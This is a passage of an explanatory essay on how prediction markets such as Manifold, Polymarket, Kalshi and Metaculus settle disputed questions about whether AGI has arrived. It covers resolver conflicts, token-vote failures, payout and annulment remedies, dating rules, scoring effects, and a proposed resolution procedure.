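On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, tied the series to a different market. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* now resolves no automatically if the baseline market's answers for 2026 and every earlier year are no. If any answer is yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding.

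Requiring a yes from both the baseline market and the later review makes a mistaken yes less likely and a mistaken no more likely. Suppose their errors are independent. If AGI has arrived and each has an 80 percent chance of a correct yes, the old market resolves yes only 64 percent of the time. If AGI hasn't arrived, and the chance of a mistaken yes is 5 percent in the baseline market and 20 percent in the review, the old market has a 1 percent chance of resolving yes.

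The baseline is *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, dreev's own market on Manifold. He called its definition a work in progress and told people not to trade yet, but they did. He bets in the market too, and has promised to explain his reasoning, hear objections and hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. That promise is useful, but he also decides when a handover is necessary. The moderators would have done better to choose a baseline whose resolver had no bets in it.

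The change of resolver may already have affected prices. When a trader asked why the 2027 market had fallen, another suggested that people had realized moderators would decide it and would be "predictably more conservative" than the creator. Others blamed fading excitement about new models. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the whole fall reflected news about AI.

### Token votes and staff decisions

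On Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA decide a market's outcome once traders have disputed it twice. Voters stake their tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit some to the winners. This rewards people for voting as they expect others to. The truth is usually the easiest answer to coordinate on, and UMA holders also want the system to stay trusted, because their tokens would lose value if it didn't.

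This failed in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US. An apparent agreement in February had fallen apart, and voters had already decided it didn't count. Astral Codex Ten describes how a group of yes bettors tried again when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the answer should be no. Voters normally follow such advice, but they had no time to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, which ended 99 percent for yes.

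An AGI market could fail in the same way, because traders can easily find an argument for yes in an executive's remarks. Precedent offers limited protection. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a few UMA community members had disproportionate influence over decisions until July 2025. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement uses the phrase "consensus of credible reporting", which voters apply inconsistently. They refused to rely on news reports for a Detroit motor race in 2025 but accepted them for New York's Democratic mayoral primary, although both markets' rules allowed them.

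In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall objects that large UMA holders can vote on markets in which they have bet. He proposes using an AI model as the judge and fixing the exact model and prompt before trading starts, so that traders could inspect the judge first. The model would also have no bets in the market. The idea suits routine questions better than the question of whether AGI has arrived, because the model would probably come from a company whose own product, or a rival's, was being judged.

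Kalshi's staff settle its markets themselves. This is quicker and makes it clear who is responsible, but it leaves a lot to their discretion. In February 2026, Kalshi traders traded more than $47 million on who would perform at the Super Bowl half-time show. The rapper Cardi B danced in the background and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Kalshi's rules excluded people who danced without singing or playing an instrument, but its staff decided it was unclear whether she had sung.

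The law firm Steptoe reports that Kalshi froze trading and paid out at the last price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Polymarket, which had a market on the same performance, settled it as yes. One Kalshi trader who had bet on yes complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

Paying out at the last price is less neutral than it looks. That price was the traders' estimate of what the resolver would decide. If they expect every disputed AGI market to pay out at the last price instead, they have less reason to study the AI system and more reason to push the price up or down just before the freeze.

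### Waiting, splitting the payout or annulling

Suppose six people on a 15-member panel vote that a system is AGI and nine vote that it is not. The resolver can wait, settle the question at 40 percent, cancel it, or settle it later and backdate the resolution.

**Waiting** helps when evidence is missing, for example because nobody has run a required test, but it rarely settles a dispute over what words mean. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly" meant, and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that an arbiter had to decide. Waiting also distorts market prices, because at 5 percent interest a share certain to pay $1 in two years is worth only about 91 cents today.

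**A percentage payout** suits a case where the event partly happened or the rules fairly support two readings. After the panel's vote, a yes share would pay 40 cents and a no share 60 cents. This keeps more information than a plain no. But it also gives traders who hold yes shares and expect a clear no a reason to start a dispute, since their shares would pay 40 cents instead of nothing. Only an independent panel should choose the percentage, and the rules should allow for such a payout before anyone bets.

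**Annulment** returns everyone's stake, or leaves the forecasts unscored. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, dreev argues that it should be a last resort. He imagines someone who bets that aliens will arrive by Christmas, collects if they do, and otherwise complains that "aliens" was ambiguous until everyone gets a refund. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that annulment may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under every outcome.

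AGI questions usually fail that test, because hardly anyone disputes whether a weak system is AGI. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a clear yes, a 25 percent chance of a dispute and a 70 percent chance of a clear no. If the resolver annuls every disputed case, only the clear ones affect profits, and the fair price is 5 ÷ 75, or about 7 cents. If half of the disputed systems deserved a yes, the chance of AGI is 17.5 percent. The price would be less than half of that, even if every trader estimated the chances perfectly.

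Metaculus resolves a question by its written text whenever it can. When it can't, it marks the question Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or Annulled if the question itself was flawed, for example because it relied on an assumption that proved false. It scores neither kind, and before April 2023 it called both Ambiguous.

The question should resolve as Ambiguous if reports conflict over whether a system passed a required test. It might instead be annulled if everyone agrees on what the system did, but the rules don't specify whether a video game could be paused while the system computed its next move. Administrators can clarify the rules of an open question, but they try not to change its meaning substantially once people have forecast on it. They also require stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about unclear wording after the question has closed.

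### Which date to record

A resolver should normally record the date AGI arrived, not the date a committee agreed that it had. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI works this way, as do its other questions about when something will happen.

A market that back-dates AGI to a system's release needs a deadline for scoring the system, or it could never safely pay out on "no". Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system from its release to customers if judges announce within six months that it scored above 95 percent on a set of mental abilities. A system released in December 2026 could therefore count for that year even if its score came out in May 2027.

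A yearly poll is a less reliable way to find the date. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, the creator asks each January whether AGI existed in the previous year, and the market resolves to the first year that wins a majority. Suppose most people say no every January through 2029, then decide in January 2030 that AGI has existed since 2026. The market would resolve to 2029, because the 2030 poll asks only about the year just ended. Asking "In which year did AGI first exist?" would avoid this.

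The resolver also has to separate the date of the event from the date on which a source reports it. Hall describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, whose outcome depended on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the next day, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. Polymarket avoided this problem in a market on whether a large earthquake would happen before August 2025 by allowing until 7 August for the earthquake to appear on the official list.

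An answer can be given an earlier date without discarding every forecast made after that date. Metaculus forbids closing a question retroactively when the timing of the event affects the answer, because doing so would distort the forecasts. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and a yes would erase all forecasts made after the arrival. Later forecasts would then count only if the answer was no, so people would have a reason to enter probabilities lower than they believed.

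### Correcting a mistake

Platforms are much more willing to correct a resolution than to redo payouts. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if it finds an error, but under its competition rules the correction generally doesn't change prizes it has already announced. Manifold's moderators can overturn a creator's decision that everyone agrees is wrong, but should let a defensible one stand.

Polymarket is stricter. Polymarket Guide's *The Resolution Process* explains that later votes can't change a resolved market. A proposal that was valid when made also stands if contrary evidence appears later. If a company announced AGI on Monday and withdrew the claim on Thursday, a market on whether it would make the announcement should still pay yes, but a market on whether AGI exists should not. The rules of the second market therefore need to delay payment until outsiders have had time to test the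 system.

### What a bad settlement does to scores and prices

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who said 30 percent gets (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.3² = 0.09 if it is no. If the resolver settles at 40 percent and weights the two penalties accordingly, the result is

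0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25

| Forecast | Penalty if yes | Penalty if no | Penalty if settled at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

A 40 percent settlement gives even someone who forecast exactly 40 percent a penalty of 0.24. Everyone's score includes this 0.24, so it doesn't change who did better on the question. It does make forecasters' averages look worse when compared with those of people who answered clearer questions. Annulling the question avoids this but also removes any credit for having been close.

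A mistaken yes is much more damaging to a careful sceptic. Someone who gave 5 percent scores 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. If other forecasters gave 30 percent, one mistaken yes would put the sceptic further behind them than four correct answers of no would put the sceptic ahead.

Traders allow for such errors in advance. Suppose a trader believes there is a 5 percent chance that AGI will arrive by the deadline. If it does, there is a 10 percent risk that the resolver wrongly says no, and if it doesn't, there is an 8 percent risk of a wrong yes. A share is then worth

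0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.121

or about 12 cents. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the chance of a wrong yes. With these risks, the share would be worth 8 cents even if AGI were impossible, and only 90 cents if it were certain.

The trader's belief equals the price minus the risk of a wrong yes, divided by 1 minus the sum of both risks. Here that is (0.121 − 0.08) ÷ 0.82, or 5 percent. If the risk of a wrong yes were 4 percent, the same price would imply a belief of about 9 percent. Nobody knows these risks to within a few percentage points, so a low price on a badly defined AGI market doesn't show whether the trader's belief is 5 percent or 9 percent.

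### A procedure for the resolver

1. **Before anyone bets, name the resolver and a substitute.** Publish their bets, shareholdings and employers, and replace anyone who would gain from either answer.
2. **When someone claims a yes, write down exactly what is in dispute.** Separate missing facts from unclear words.
3. **If facts are missing, set one deadline for them,** such as 90 days. List the tests that would settle the matter and ask people with no stake to run them.
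4. **If words are unclear, read them as a reasonable trader would have when the market opened.** Ignore definitions that anyone proposed after seeing the system's results.
5. **If two readings still seem equally fair, use the remedy in the rules.** Without one, annul the question. Don't invent a percentage after the bets are in.
6. **Record when the system first met the criteria,** using the kind of date the rules name, and record the date of the decision separately.
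7. **Publish a draft decision with reasons, and allow two weeks for factual objections before paying.** After that, correct the public record if new evidence appears, but leave the payments alone unless there was fraud.
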